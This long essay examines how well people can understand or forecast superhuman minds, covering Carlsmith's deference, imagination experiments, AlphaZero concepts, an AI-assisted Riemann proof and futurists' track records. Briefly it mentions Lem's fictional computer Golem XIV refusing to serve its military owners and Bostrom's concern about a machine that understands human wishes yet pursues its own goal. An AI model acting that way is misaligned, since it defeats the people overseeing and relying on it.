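The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what it would mean to defer to minds that know far more than we do. He imagines perhaps ten million digital minds descended from human ones, each running on enough computers to fill a 50-storey building. They spend 1,000 years trying to understand everything that people have ever wanted to understand, in art and economics as well as physics.

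In what Carlsmith calls concrete deference, we expect such minds to have answers to our questions. They would know which drugs cure which cancers, and perhaps which animals are conscious. In sublime deference, we expect them to think about subjects we can't conceive of, and to have dropped or replaced many of our questions. His example is someone in 1500 who expects people today to have discovered the best techniques of exorcism. Nobody did, because most people stopped attributing illness to demons.

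Carlsmith thinks both attitudes are partly right. He expects many present concepts to survive, since people know vastly more about rocks than they once did and still call them rocks. He expects more upheaval in areas where people are clearly confused, such as consciousness and population ethics, the study of how to value lives that may never begin.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to leave instructions. If a donor in 1500 had endowed a fund to pay for the best exorcist in the city, the trustees today might reasonably spend the money on psychiatry, but they would be guessing, and the donor might have been appalled. Anyone applying a law that tells future machines to protect "whatever is conscious" might have to make a similar guess if the concept of consciousness is abandoned, as medicine abandoned demonic possession.

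Carlsmith compares the distance between us and the giant minds to that between a mouse and Einstein, but many of his examples involve a smaller gap. Cave-dwellers, for instance, had no concept of an electron, but a baby from a Stone Age family would presumably learn about electrons if it grew up and went to school today. These examples make it likely that future minds will have questions we have never thought of, but they aren't evidence that we couldn't learn to ask those questions.

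### Alien animals and missing causes

In 1994 the psychologist Thomas Ward published experiments in which college students imagined animals on a planet very different from Earth. He asked them to draw one animal, then another of the same species, then one of a different species. They could draw anything, yet most of the animals were symmetrical from left to right and had familiar sense organs and limbs, such as eyes and legs. In further experiments, students who were told that the creature had feathers tended to add wings and a beak, while those told that it had scales tended to add fins and gills.

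The students invented by altering what they knew. An animal with three eyes on stalks is only partly new, because it keeps the assumptions that animals have eyes and that eyes belong on a head. Ward found much the same in the creatures of published science fiction, so practice and a wish to be original don't seem to remove the habit. But the students had a few minutes and no reason to work hard, so the experiment doesn't show the most that people can imagine. Some familiar features may also be good guesses, since an animal on any planet would benefit from sensing its surroundings.

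People who write about the future of AI may have the same habit. Dickens (2026), in *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, criticised animal welfare campaigners who expect AI to transform technology while factory farming carries on. He thought either AI progress would slow or superintelligence would make the future "radically weird". His examples were Dyson spheres (structures that capture most of a star's energy), molecular nanotechnology, digital minds, self-replicating space probes, and "still-weirder things that nobody's conceived of".

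A commenter called titotal replied that this future wasn't especially weird, because it only assumed that superintelligence would soon build every technology people have already proposed. titotal added that someone from 1965 would be baffled by a world where people carry immensely powerful computers in their pockets but no astronaut has gone further than the moon.

The complaint about the list is fair. John von Neumann worked on self-replicating machines in the 1940s, Freeman Dyson published his idea in 1960, and Drexler was popularising nanotechnology by the 1980s. Only the last item on Dickens's list allows for anything unconceived, and it has no content. But the example from 1965 illustrates a different mistake. People then knew about computers and spaceflight, and Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, predicted home computers and portable communications equipment that year. Most people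 would have been surprised by which technology flourished. They would have had more trouble imagining that people would earn a living by filming themselves playing computer games.

Dickens answered that it was reasonable to call AI too unpredictable to plan around. He objected to people who confidently forecast that AI will make cultivated meat cheap and then assume that today's regulators will still be in the way. Forecasters tend to assume that whatever they leave out will stay the same, but Dickens noted in a footnote that predicting no change in governments is still a prediction.

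Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein had measured a similar effect in 1978. They showed people a list of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how many of every hundred failures each would cause. Some people saw six named causes plus "all other problems". Others saw the same list with three of the named causes removed. The table gives the average answers for one of the shorter lists.

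| Cause | Full list | Shorter list |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | Removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | Removed |
| Vandalism | 5.1% | Removed |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% |

People with the shorter list should have counted the three missing causes under "all other problems", raising it to 46.8%, but they gave it only 14.0%. When a different three causes were removed, they gave it 22.7% when it should have been 61.1%. Experienced mechanics were also insensitive to the missing causes.

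The answers in the right-hand column are close to what you get by deleting the three missing causes and scaling up the rest in proportion. Battery failures, for instance, would rise from 26.4% to 43.2%, which is exactly the figure people gave. They answered as though the missing causes did not exist, even though drivers generally know about ignition trouble.

Edward Hirt and John Castellan suggested in 1988 that people may have counted some missing causes under related ones still on the list, such as a faulty ignition under "battery". If so, the figure for "all other problems" was low partly because of how people classified the causes. This probably explains some of the effect, but it wouldn't help a forecaster much, because someone who classifies an unfamiliar danger as a familiar one is likely to prepare for the familiar one.

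The psychologists had deliberately removed important causes, and the size of the error depended on that choice, so the result doesn't mean that every catch-all should be three times larger. The experiment also tested an easier task than forecasting the future of intelligence, because people overlooked things they already knew about and could have remembered, which is impossible for things nobody has thought of.

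### Theories that scientists failed to think of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford thinks the best scientists have the same problem. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argued that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory because it was the best they could think of, when the evidence equally supported one that nobody had yet conceived. He infers that today's scientists are probably in the same position.

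Stanford draws many of his cases from the study of heredity. In 1868 Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. This would explain why children resemble their parents. But parent and child might also be alike because both grew from the same line of hereditary material, with nothing passing from the parent's grown body. Stanford argues that Darwin never considered this possibility. When Darwin's cousin Francis Galton proposed a theory like this in an 1875 essay, Darwin wrote to him that the essay was excessively difficult to understand.

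A leading reply to Stanford is that the past is a poor guide because science has grown so much. The philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach estimated that scientists have done about four-fifths of all scientific work since 1950, and that hardly any of the most successful theories have been overturned in that time. Most of Stanford's examples come from before then, when few people were searching and their instruments were crude. Stanford has answered that modern science may be worse than earlier science at finding radical alternatives, because peer review and competition for grants reward safe projects.

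Fahrbach's reply is the stronger argument for theories like the atomic theory of matter, which thousands of independent experiments have tested. It is weak when applied to the future of intelligence. On that subject we are more like the naturalists of 1868 than like modern chemists, because we have no comparable theory of what minds might become, and hardly anyone has tested the ideas people do have.

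Stanford's history can't show that anything is unconceivable, because somebody later conceived every theory in it. Darwin was a highly imaginative scientist, yet he couldn't follow the idea in Galton's essay, and schoolchildren now learn a better version of it in a few lessons. When an expert fails to understand a new idea, the cause may be a poor explanation or an old habit of thought.

### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

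Until recently, nobody could compare human ideas with those of another kind of mind. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts could be recovered from the program's internal workings. This suggests that at least some ideas come from the subject and not from the mind studying it.

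AlphaZero also learned concepts that humans lacked. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for these by comparing the lines of play it preferred with weaker ones it had rejected, and finding patterns in its network that distinguished the two. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and human games did not already account for it.

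They then taught some of these concepts to four grandmasters. Each player first tried a set of puzzles alone, then saw AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The teaching used no words, since the concepts had no names. All four agreed with AlphaZero's moves more often on the new puzzles than on the first set, though the lessons failed for one concept.

This is good evidence that people can learn some ideas nobody had conceived. But with only four players, a few lucky guesses could account for part of the improvement. Choosing AlphaZero's move also doesn't prove that a player understands the concept behind it. More importantly, Schut and colleagues excluded any concept that the weaker program couldn't learn. That made sense for a study of teaching, but concepts beyond human reach, if AlphaZero has any, were the most likely to be excluded.

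Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found signs of such a gap. They tested how accurately they could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, at each stage of processing in another network that plays at grandmaster level. Accuracy was up to 85% in the early layers but fell to between 50 and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength.

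Once the network has used a fact about the centre of the board to help choose a move, it may no longer need to store that fact, just as a human player announcing a move leaves out most of the reasons. This would be a more mundane explanation for the low scores in the deeper layers than the researchers' description of them as drifting towards "alien representations". Even if those layers do contain something new, the low scores show only that it isn't one of the human concepts the researchers tested for. A person might still be able to learn it.

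### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and no readable paper came with it. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge explained that the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge set the direction, but Claude did much of the later work in areas of number theory he hadn't mastered.

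People had confirmed the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved that exact statement. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted every step. Two of those programs come with a proof, based on ordinary set theory, that they can't accept a false result.

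To do any of this, people needed to understand only what the theorem says and why the checkers are reliable, not why the hypothesis is true. So people can justifiably accept a conclusion whose reasons none of them has followed, and relying on machines takes much less faith. But the method needs an exact statement and exact rules for what counts as a valid step. If a machine recommended a way of organising society that no human had thought of, experts would have no such statement to vet and Lean would have nothing to check.

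Understanding came much more slowly. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked this proof the least "digested" of three new AI-assisted results. Still, outsiders had a rough outline almost at once. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into 14 components and summarizes it in three short paragraphs. The hypothesis says that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. The proof limits how high a certain sum over primes can rise in particular stretches of numbers. A zero to the right of the line would break that limit, and the function's symmetry then rules out zeros to the left.

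Nearly all the difficulty lies in proving the limit. The proof takes a chain of constructions about as long as the square root of the numbers involved, so a sum up to a million needs about a thousand constructions. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein started a human-readable account with the help of several AI models. By 22 November it was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove outright (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The computer had checked everything, but a specialist working fast could explain how the parts fitted together but not yet why each was true.

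The length of the proof was a poor measure of its difficulty. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. Rubinstein had checked it by the next day. At one line a minute and 2,000 hours a year, a reader would need about 140 years for the original and about eight months for the short version. Someone who saw only the first proof might have concluded that no human could ever follow it, but would have had to reconsider five days later.

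A shorter proof isn't always easier to understand. Sernau's team also posted a "readable" edition of 300,000 lines, about four times as long as the compact one. Some proofs are also hard to shorten. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map, they used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. Other mathematicians had reduced the number to 633 by 1997, still far too many to check by hand. Perhaps some truths have no short explanation. That would be a limit on human understanding, but a mundane one, since people can understand each of the 633 cases and lack only the patience to go through them all.

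A readable explanation also has to match the reasoning it is meant to explain. Torres describes how Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the computer-checked Lean proof of OpenAI's earlier result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, did not correspond to the accompanying written proof. A mathematician could have studied the written proof for months without learning why the checked one works. Similarly, when a machine is asked to explain a possibility that no human has thought of, its explanation may be clear and satisfying but have little to do with how it reached its conclusion.

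If machines solve hard problems first, people may also have fewer occasions to invent new concepts, even if their capacity to understand is as unlimited as Deutsch believes. Mathematicians value hard problems partly for the concepts they invent while failing to solve them. In September, before the Navier–Stokes result, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution could appear in a way that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances".

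### What evidence would decide the question

If people come to understand an idea, that proves it was within their reach, but if they fail, a better explanation might still make it clear to them. Nobody could have told from Darwin's letter to Galton whether Darwin had met a limit of the human mind or a badly written essay. Evidence for McGinn's view therefore has to come from a pattern of failures that differs from what one would expect if the ideas were merely long or unfamiliar.

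A fairer version of the AlphaZero study could begin to test whether people can learn any concept. Researchers could choose concepts at random from those that most improve the program's play, without first removing the ones that are hard to teach, and give strong players years of lessons instead of a few puzzles. If the share of concepts that nobody had learned kept falling as the teaching improved, the result would support Deutsch. If it levelled off, and the remaining concepts were not longer or more complicated than the ones people had learned, something other than size would be stopping people. Three or four such concepts would be better evidence that some ideas are closed to the human mind than anything McGinn had in 1989.

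Deutsch's view can be tested on the Riemann proof without a new experiment. Alpöge expects the method to extend to a wider family of functions. If number theorists who have studied the short version can carry out such an extension without AI, they will have understood the proof in a way that no computer check can establish. If they can still only confirm and quote it after ten or twenty years, that will count against Deutsch, though less so if the best mathematicians have lost interest because machines do the work faster. *An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao, 2026) proposes a project to improve human understanding of a related problem. Projects like that would help show whether mathematicians are unable to understand such proofs or have just not tried.

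Neither test covers questions that people cannot ask. Riemann posed his question in 1859, and the machine only answered it. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) raises the possibility that AI will "solve" mathematics as many people think it has solved chess, but chess has fixed rules and mathematicians keep thinking of new things to study. Evidence for Carlsmith's sublime deference would be a question that machines raised themselves, that demonstrably led them to discoveries people could check, and that no one could explain to a human in any form. There is no clear example so far, but people will be able to look for one as AI takes over more of the research.

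Whether people could ever learn the missing ideas may matter less to someone with a decision to make soon than it does to philosophers. A minister who has to choose by the spring can't use an idea that would take her thirty years to learn, any more than one she could never learn. But the answer matters a great deal for what to build in the meantime. If people can learn the ideas, money spent on teaching and explanation will let them go on making their own decisions. If they can't, the money would do more good spent on checkers like the ones that certified the Riemann proof, and on finding out how far similar checkers can work outside mathematics.

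## How past speculation about the future has fared

In 1948 the British physicist Patrick Blackett forecast how atomic weapons would develop up to about 1960. He thought bombs would stay in the kiloton range because no target would justify a bigger one. By 1954 the United States had exploded a 15-megaton bomb. In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a nonfiction book about the future, the Polish science fiction writer Stanisław Lem cited Blackett's forecast as a warning. He also mentioned Edward Bellamy, whose nineteenth-century novel about the year 2000 deliberately left out inventions unknown at the time.

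People who score old forecasts start from what the forecaster wrote, so they catch failed forecasts like Blackett's but miss omissions like Bellamy's.

The share of a forecast's predictions that came true doesn't measure how many important developments it missed. Suppose someone in 1967 listed 100 developments to expect by 2000, and 45 of them happened. The list scores 45% whether it included three-quarters of the 60 important developments in those years or a tenth of 450. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to list everything important that happened, and people would disagree about whether the internet counts as one development or fifty. Kyle Stanford's history of theories that scientists failed to conceive is one of the few attempts to study omissions directly.

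### Lem's guide to possible technologies

Lem gave several reasons why prophecies fail. Some new fields, such as cybernetics, surprise even the experts. Forecasters also extend present trends in straight lines, which is why nineteenth-century artists drew skies full of balloons and writers in the 1960s gave spaceships helmsmen and watch officers. People also expect history to have endings, as novels do. If you had told a thinker in the 1930s that two hostile camps would each be able to annihilate the other, Lem thought, the thinker would have predicted either total destruction or total disarmament. By 1964 the two camps had lived with the threat for about fifteen years without either happening.

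He therefore started from what was already known and looked for things people might one day be able to do, "no matter how improbable their actualization". He mostly didn't say when or whether anyone would do them. On the website Lem.pl, he compares the book to a climbing guide to the Alps, whose author doesn't claim that every climber must reach every peak.

*Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* (Brown, 2026) is mainly about Lem's ideas on machines that outthink people. Lem imagined an "intelligence amplifier" that people could use without understanding how it worked, just as they use their own brains. He thought such a machine would have to develop by something like evolution, because people could not design it step by step. He also expected it to work approximately rather than by strict logic, and he saw promise in perceptrons, simple networks that could learn to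 recognise letters.

Brown thinks Lem anticipated deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. That is a fair reading, but Lem did not have to conceive of the idea himself, because Frank Rosenblatt had introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. Lem's achievement was to pick the approach that eventually succeeded at a time when programs with explicit rules looked more promising. This was hard, since most AI researchers lost interest in perceptrons a few years later and took decades to regain it.

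Lem predicted that thinking machines would not revolt and that nobody would build artificial people, because nobody would need any. Instead he expected "surprises, problems, and dangers that we cannot even imagine today". This was probably right, but too general to help anyone prepare for a particular danger. He also asked whether automation would eventually exclude people from the domain of technology altogether. He warned that he would not always find clear answers to such questions.

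Lem assessed his own predictions in 1991, in a reply to an old review by the philosopher Leszek Kołakowski. He pointed to his chapter on "phantomatics", now called virtual reality, which described both the simulated worlds and their use in teaching. The New Inquiry's *The Art of Conjecturing* quotes him asking whether this was not enough "to speak of predictive accuracy". Electronic Book Review's *From Virtual Reality to Phantomatics and Back* finds his case convincing. Joanna Zylinska, who translated the book into English, also counts search engines, nanotechnology and the limits of the search for alien intelligence among his successes.

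Lem told one interviewer that the book was the only one of his nonfiction works he was happy with, but according to Antikythera's *Existential Technologies*, he also called it "a dreadful text full of showing off".

His successes are less exact than these lists suggest. A review on Lem.pl's *Summa Technologiae* page notes that he imagined almost everything in a more advanced form than exists today. For instance, his phantomatics connects directly to the nerves, and his thinking machines are conscious. This is hard to call a mistake because he gave no dates. Building something proves that it was possible, but nobody can count the claim as a failure while someone might still build it, so a tally of his successes can rise but will hardly ever fall. Lem also discussed the moral problems of teleportation, for example, and nobody can yet mark that as wrong.

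Some of Lem's claims failed, including that there would be no market for artificial people. Companies now sell chatbots as friends and romantic partners. He also expected machine minds to have little in common with ours. In his 1973 story *Golem XIV*, a military computer refuses to serve the Pentagon and shares only curiosity with human beings. Today's leading models learned from human writing and readily imitate human manners and feelings. Brown defends Lem by pointing out that the models' abilities are uneven in ways that no person's are. The story also describes a machine that has no personality of its own but can take on any personality through contact with people, which fits a chatbot rather well.

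Lem's closest match to the way people now train such models is a comic story in *The Cyberiad*, in which an inventor called Trurl builds a machine to write poetry. *The Future of AI* (Krzanowski and Polak, 2021) explains that Trurl sees every poet as a product of a civilisation, so he gives the machine the entire history of civilisation. To do this, he has to simulate that history from the beginning of the universe. The machine first produces garbage, then more masterpieces than anyone wants. Lem imagined that a machine could get its abilities from human culture, but not that reading what people had written would be enough. He also wrote so many stories that a reader in 2026 was likely to find one that fitted.

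### The routes in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Fifty years after Lem, Bostrom gave a more orderly list in *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes five routes to minds greater than ours. Two are artificial intelligence and whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in fine detail and simulating it on a computer. People might also improve human biology (for example, by selecting embryos), connect brains to computers, or organise themselves into better networks. Bostrom thought AI might plausibly succeed first, but gave emulation some chance of being quicker.

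Among the paths to superintelligence that Bostrom listed, AI has led by a wide margin. A scorer would mark the list as correct, though "artificial intelligence" covers almost anything a programmer might try. Bostrom discussed machines that would learn like children, machines that would rewrite their own programs, and the computing power needed to repeat evolution, but he did not describe the method that worked.

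That method starts with a network that guesses the next word in a text. After each guess, the training program adjusts the network's connections to make the correct word slightly more likely. Developers repeat this over an enormous amount of human writing, then train the network further by rewarding answers that people prefer and solutions that pass a test. The network develops its own way of representing what words mean, without being given a dictionary (Wright, 2026). Earlier researchers had thought they would need to build in the connection between words and meanings. In a 2018 lecture, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said it worked much better to start with "no linguistic knowledge whatsoever".

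Bostrom expected that once a system could read well, it might quickly absorb much of what is on the internet. Language models instead learned to read by training on text from the internet.

Abilities also arrived in a different order than Bostrom expected. He thought that anyone who built a machine that understood language as well as an adult would already have built, or be very close to building, one that could do everything else people can do. Models were fluent in the early 2020s but could not yet work reliably through a task that takes a person a day, and in 2026 they were still worse than experts at judging research. A few years may count as very close by Bostrom's standards, but during those years companies sold fluent machines with large gaps in their abilities, a situation his book hardly prepares readers for.

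Bostrom also spent much of the book on the difficulty of expressing a human value in a form that a machine could use. In one example, a machine with the goal of making people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. Models trained on text usually don't interpret a request for smiles this way. This doesn't refute his main worry, because he had allowed for a machine that understood what people meant and pursued its own goal anyway. But he treated teaching a machine what people mean as a large unsolved problem, and the models learned much of it as a by-product of predicting words. He also did not anticipate that they would do much of their reasoning in ordinary sentences that people can read.

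Some of this was conceivable in 2014. In 2006 Marcus Hutter, who devised the AIXI model of an ideal agent, launched a prize for compressing a sample of Wikipedia into as little space as possible. A program that predicts text well can compress it well, and Hutter argued that doing either extremely well would take intelligence. The central idea was in print eight years before *Superintelligence*. Similarly, when Blackett wrote that bombs would stay small, the Austrian physicist Hans Thirring had already published a description of the hydrogen bomb. The forecasters either did not know of these possibilities, which would make them unknown unknowns in Rumsfeld's sense, or knew of them and underrated them. A wider search might have corrected either mistake, but it would not have found ideas that no one had yet had.

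### Novelists, futurists and a panel of experts

Most of the scored records concern individual forecasters. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports a study that he asked the firm Arb Research to carry out in 2022. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in human history, and critics had asked how well earlier thinkers had predicted the future. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction, and they became famous for their stories rather than for accurate forecasts.

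Arb collected 475 files containing about a third of the three men's nonfiction and ignored their fiction. It extracted hundreds of predictions and had contractors score them as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. The contractors also rated how far each prediction departed from the conventional wisdom of its time, from 1 for something already generally known to 5 for something no trend had suggested. The table gives results for predictions about events at least 30 years away, excluding those scored ambiguous. "Difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

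| Author | All predictions | Technology only | Difficult only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a manned expedition. He also expected people to read documents on their phone screens. But he thought ground vehicles would increasingly float a foot or two above the road. Clarke correctly expected satellites to let people contact their friends anywhere on Earth, but wrongly predicted robot explorers all over Mars by 1983.

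Karnofsky finds Asimov's predictions impressive, Heinlein's poor and Clarke's somewhere in between, and concludes that the three writers did about as well as you would expect from thoughtful people who were not trying very hard. He thinks recent forecasts about AI deserve more trust because their authors have spent thousands of hours on them and weighed objections. He argues that even a hit rate like Asimov's would be a good enough reason to take seriously the possibility that this is the most important century.

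Counting ambiguous predictions as failures lowers all three scores, to 35% for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 28% for Heinlein. The change matters most in the strictest category, which includes only difficult technology predictions with a definite date. Asimov got five of these right and one wrong, and four were ambiguous, so his score is 83% if the ambiguous ones are excluded and 50% if they count as failures.

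In the same year the blogger Dan Luu reached a much gloomier conclusion. He took names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and checked their predictions that were old enough to judge. Ray Kurzweil got 7% right, the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%, and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, based on the part of Kaku's 1997 book that Luu read. Luu could not score several others because their predictions were too vague or too far in the future.

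Luu thinks the worst forecasters applied one big idea to everything and did not learn from their mistakes. Kurzweil, for example, relied on exponential growth. In 2001 he wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. Someone whose remaining life expectancy grows that fast could expect to live indefinitely. But life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide rise came from poorer countries catching up.

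For contrast, Luu added some people he remembered as good forecasters, though he admits that choosing them from memory could bias the comparison. They included the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half right, and the early leaders of Microsoft, whose general picture of computing was remarkably accurate. All of them knew their subjects in depth. His other successful forecaster, the economist Bryan Caplan, had a perfect record, mostly because he bet against other people's rash predictions. Betting against strange outcomes is a good way to win bets, but it doesn't help anyone identify the ones that will happen.

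In 1967, in one of the best-known works of professional futurism, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes how Richard Albright assessed the list in 2002. Eight experts independently rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% met that standard. The best-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business, and the worst-rated included human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives.

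Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates that the innovations on their first list were very likely. Muehlhauser finds evidence that by "very likely" they meant more than a good chance. They gave a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, at odds between five to one against and five to one in favor, or probabilities of about 17 to 83%. If the innovations on the first list were more likely than that, Kahn and Wiener must have given each one a probability above 83%.

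The three novelists together were right 44% of the time, close to Kahn and Wiener's 45%. Karnofsky notices that interesting forecasts often come true 40 to 50% of the time, and finds this mildly encouraging. That rate may partly reflect what people find interesting. Hardly anyone publishes forecasts that are obviously true or obviously false, so published forecasts are mostly about uncertain outcomes. A hit rate near one half then shows that the forecasters could tell the plausible from the absurd, which is useful, but it doesn't show how much of the future they foresaw.

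Kahn and Wiener thought about omissions more carefully than their list suggests. They also described "surprise-free" futures, which continue known trends, and warned that over several decades the most surprising thing might be an absence of surprises. Gerard O'Neill, a physicist on Luu's list, made a similar point around 1980. He thought someone could have predicted the car before the petrol engine existed, because a steam engine could have powered it, but nobody could reasonably have predicted radio. He then forecast many space colonies by about 2010. He treated colonies like the car, as possible with known technology, and did not address whether anyone would pay for them.

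### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Unlike Luu's futurists, who mostly expected too much, recent AI forecasters mostly underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd checked 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic.

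Todd included his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030. Most people expected lower scores. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On a version of METR's measure that requires 80% success instead of 50%, most forecasters expected models to reach a time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but models reached it in April.

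The largest error was about mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. AI solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, less than two years later. Todd himself had given a 7% chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027. In the summer of 2026, a few months before the solution, leading forecasters still gave a 5% chance for that year, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. One such miss would mean little, because about one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen, but Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI every year.

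Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. He had assumed that progress, which sped up in 2024, would partly return to its earlier pace, and he had misread the benchmarks. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of success. A low score can therefore be much closer to a high one than it looks.

These misses are correlated. If one underlying cause makes AI improve faster than expected, forecasts about mathematics, programming and company revenue will all be too low. Todd's long list of errors may therefore amount to one large error that affected many questions. Forecasters who correct for it by expecting faster progress everywhere could be just as wrong if the pace changes again.

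Forecasts about society did better. Most people expected AI to have no large effect on total output or employment by late 2026, and Todd agrees that it had none. So, at least over 18 months, a forecaster could be badly wrong about what machines can do and still be right about how much the economy needs people. Someone worried about people becoming redundant needs forecasts of both.

All these questions were about things someone had already thought of. The researchers in the survey were asked when a machine would solve a famous problem, and they got the date wrong by nearly three decades. No one could have written a survey question about a development they hadn't imagined.

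### How scores depend on the scorer

Different methods can give the same person very different scores, as they have for Ray Kurzweil. Luu quotes a claim that 86% of 147 predictions by Kurzweil were right or nearly right, but put the figure at 7% after checking the Wikipedia list cited for it. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that Kurzweil marked a different set of 108 predictions, from a 1999 book, and rated 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94% in all. Karnofsky cites a project that assessed Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009 and found about as many true as false.

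Wording causes much of this disagreement. Albright's experts agreed about direct satellite broadcasts to homes but differed over "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which could mean almost anything. Kaku often wrote that something "may" happen, which is true whether or not it happens, so Luu left those statements out. Heinlein predicted that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and elsewhere that they would conquer it. A forecaster who predicts both outcomes is sure to be right about one, and can look wise if people quote only that prediction.

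Readers also credit people with predictions they never made. Some say the architect Buckminster Fuller foresaw Bitcoin because he predicted an accounting system that measured wealth as energy, and computers use energy to create Bitcoin. Luu listened to the interview behind this claim and found that Fuller's system was nothing like Bitcoin. In PBS's *Past Predictions*, Novak says that setting aside biases can be even harder when judging old predictions than when making new ones. Arb's difficulty ratings have this problem because the raters knew what had happened. They lowered the difficulty rating of Clarke's forecast about contacting friends anywhere on Earth, which removed it from the strictest category, but Karnofsky disagreed with the change.

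The choice of whose forecasts to score can matter even more. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by August 2026, four were wrong because they expected too much too soon, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This record suggests that people exaggerate AI progress, while Todd suggests the opposite. Both could be right, since bold claims attract attention and typical members of forecasting panels have no reason to make them.

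Lem is harder to judge because people returned to his book after some of its ideas had come true. Imagine 200 writers who each make ten bold predictions, with a 20% chance of getting each one right. On average, about one of them will get six or more right by luck, and later critics will write about that one. Lem's admirers can reply that he gave good reasons for preferring learning to rules. This is a better defence than counting his successes, because anyone can check an argument without knowing how many other writers made predictions.

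### From decades to centuries

Hardly any of these scores cover more than about fifty years. Polak and Krzanowski remark that many futurists describe a future well beyond their own lifetimes, so nobody can hold them to account. Anyone using the record to judge speculation about the next thousand years has to decide how quickly accuracy declines.

Kurzweil's record suggests that accuracy falls quickly as forecasters look further ahead. According to Karnofsky, about half of his predictions for ten years ahead were right, but only about a quarter of those for twenty years ahead were. If accuracy halved every decade, about one in 1,000 predictions would come true after a century. But Asimov and Clarke were right almost half the time at thirty years or more, so there is no single rate of decline. The rate depends heavily on what a forecaster predicts. A prediction that people will still fight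 wars may hold for centuries, while one about which computer chips they will use may fail within ten years.

The difficulty of a forecast depends on the speed of change as well as the number of years. If AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, a forecast for 2040 may be as hard as one for 2100 used to be. Asimov could also guess, because he knew people, that they would want to read on their phones. Forecasters will lose that advantage if inventions no longer have to suit people.

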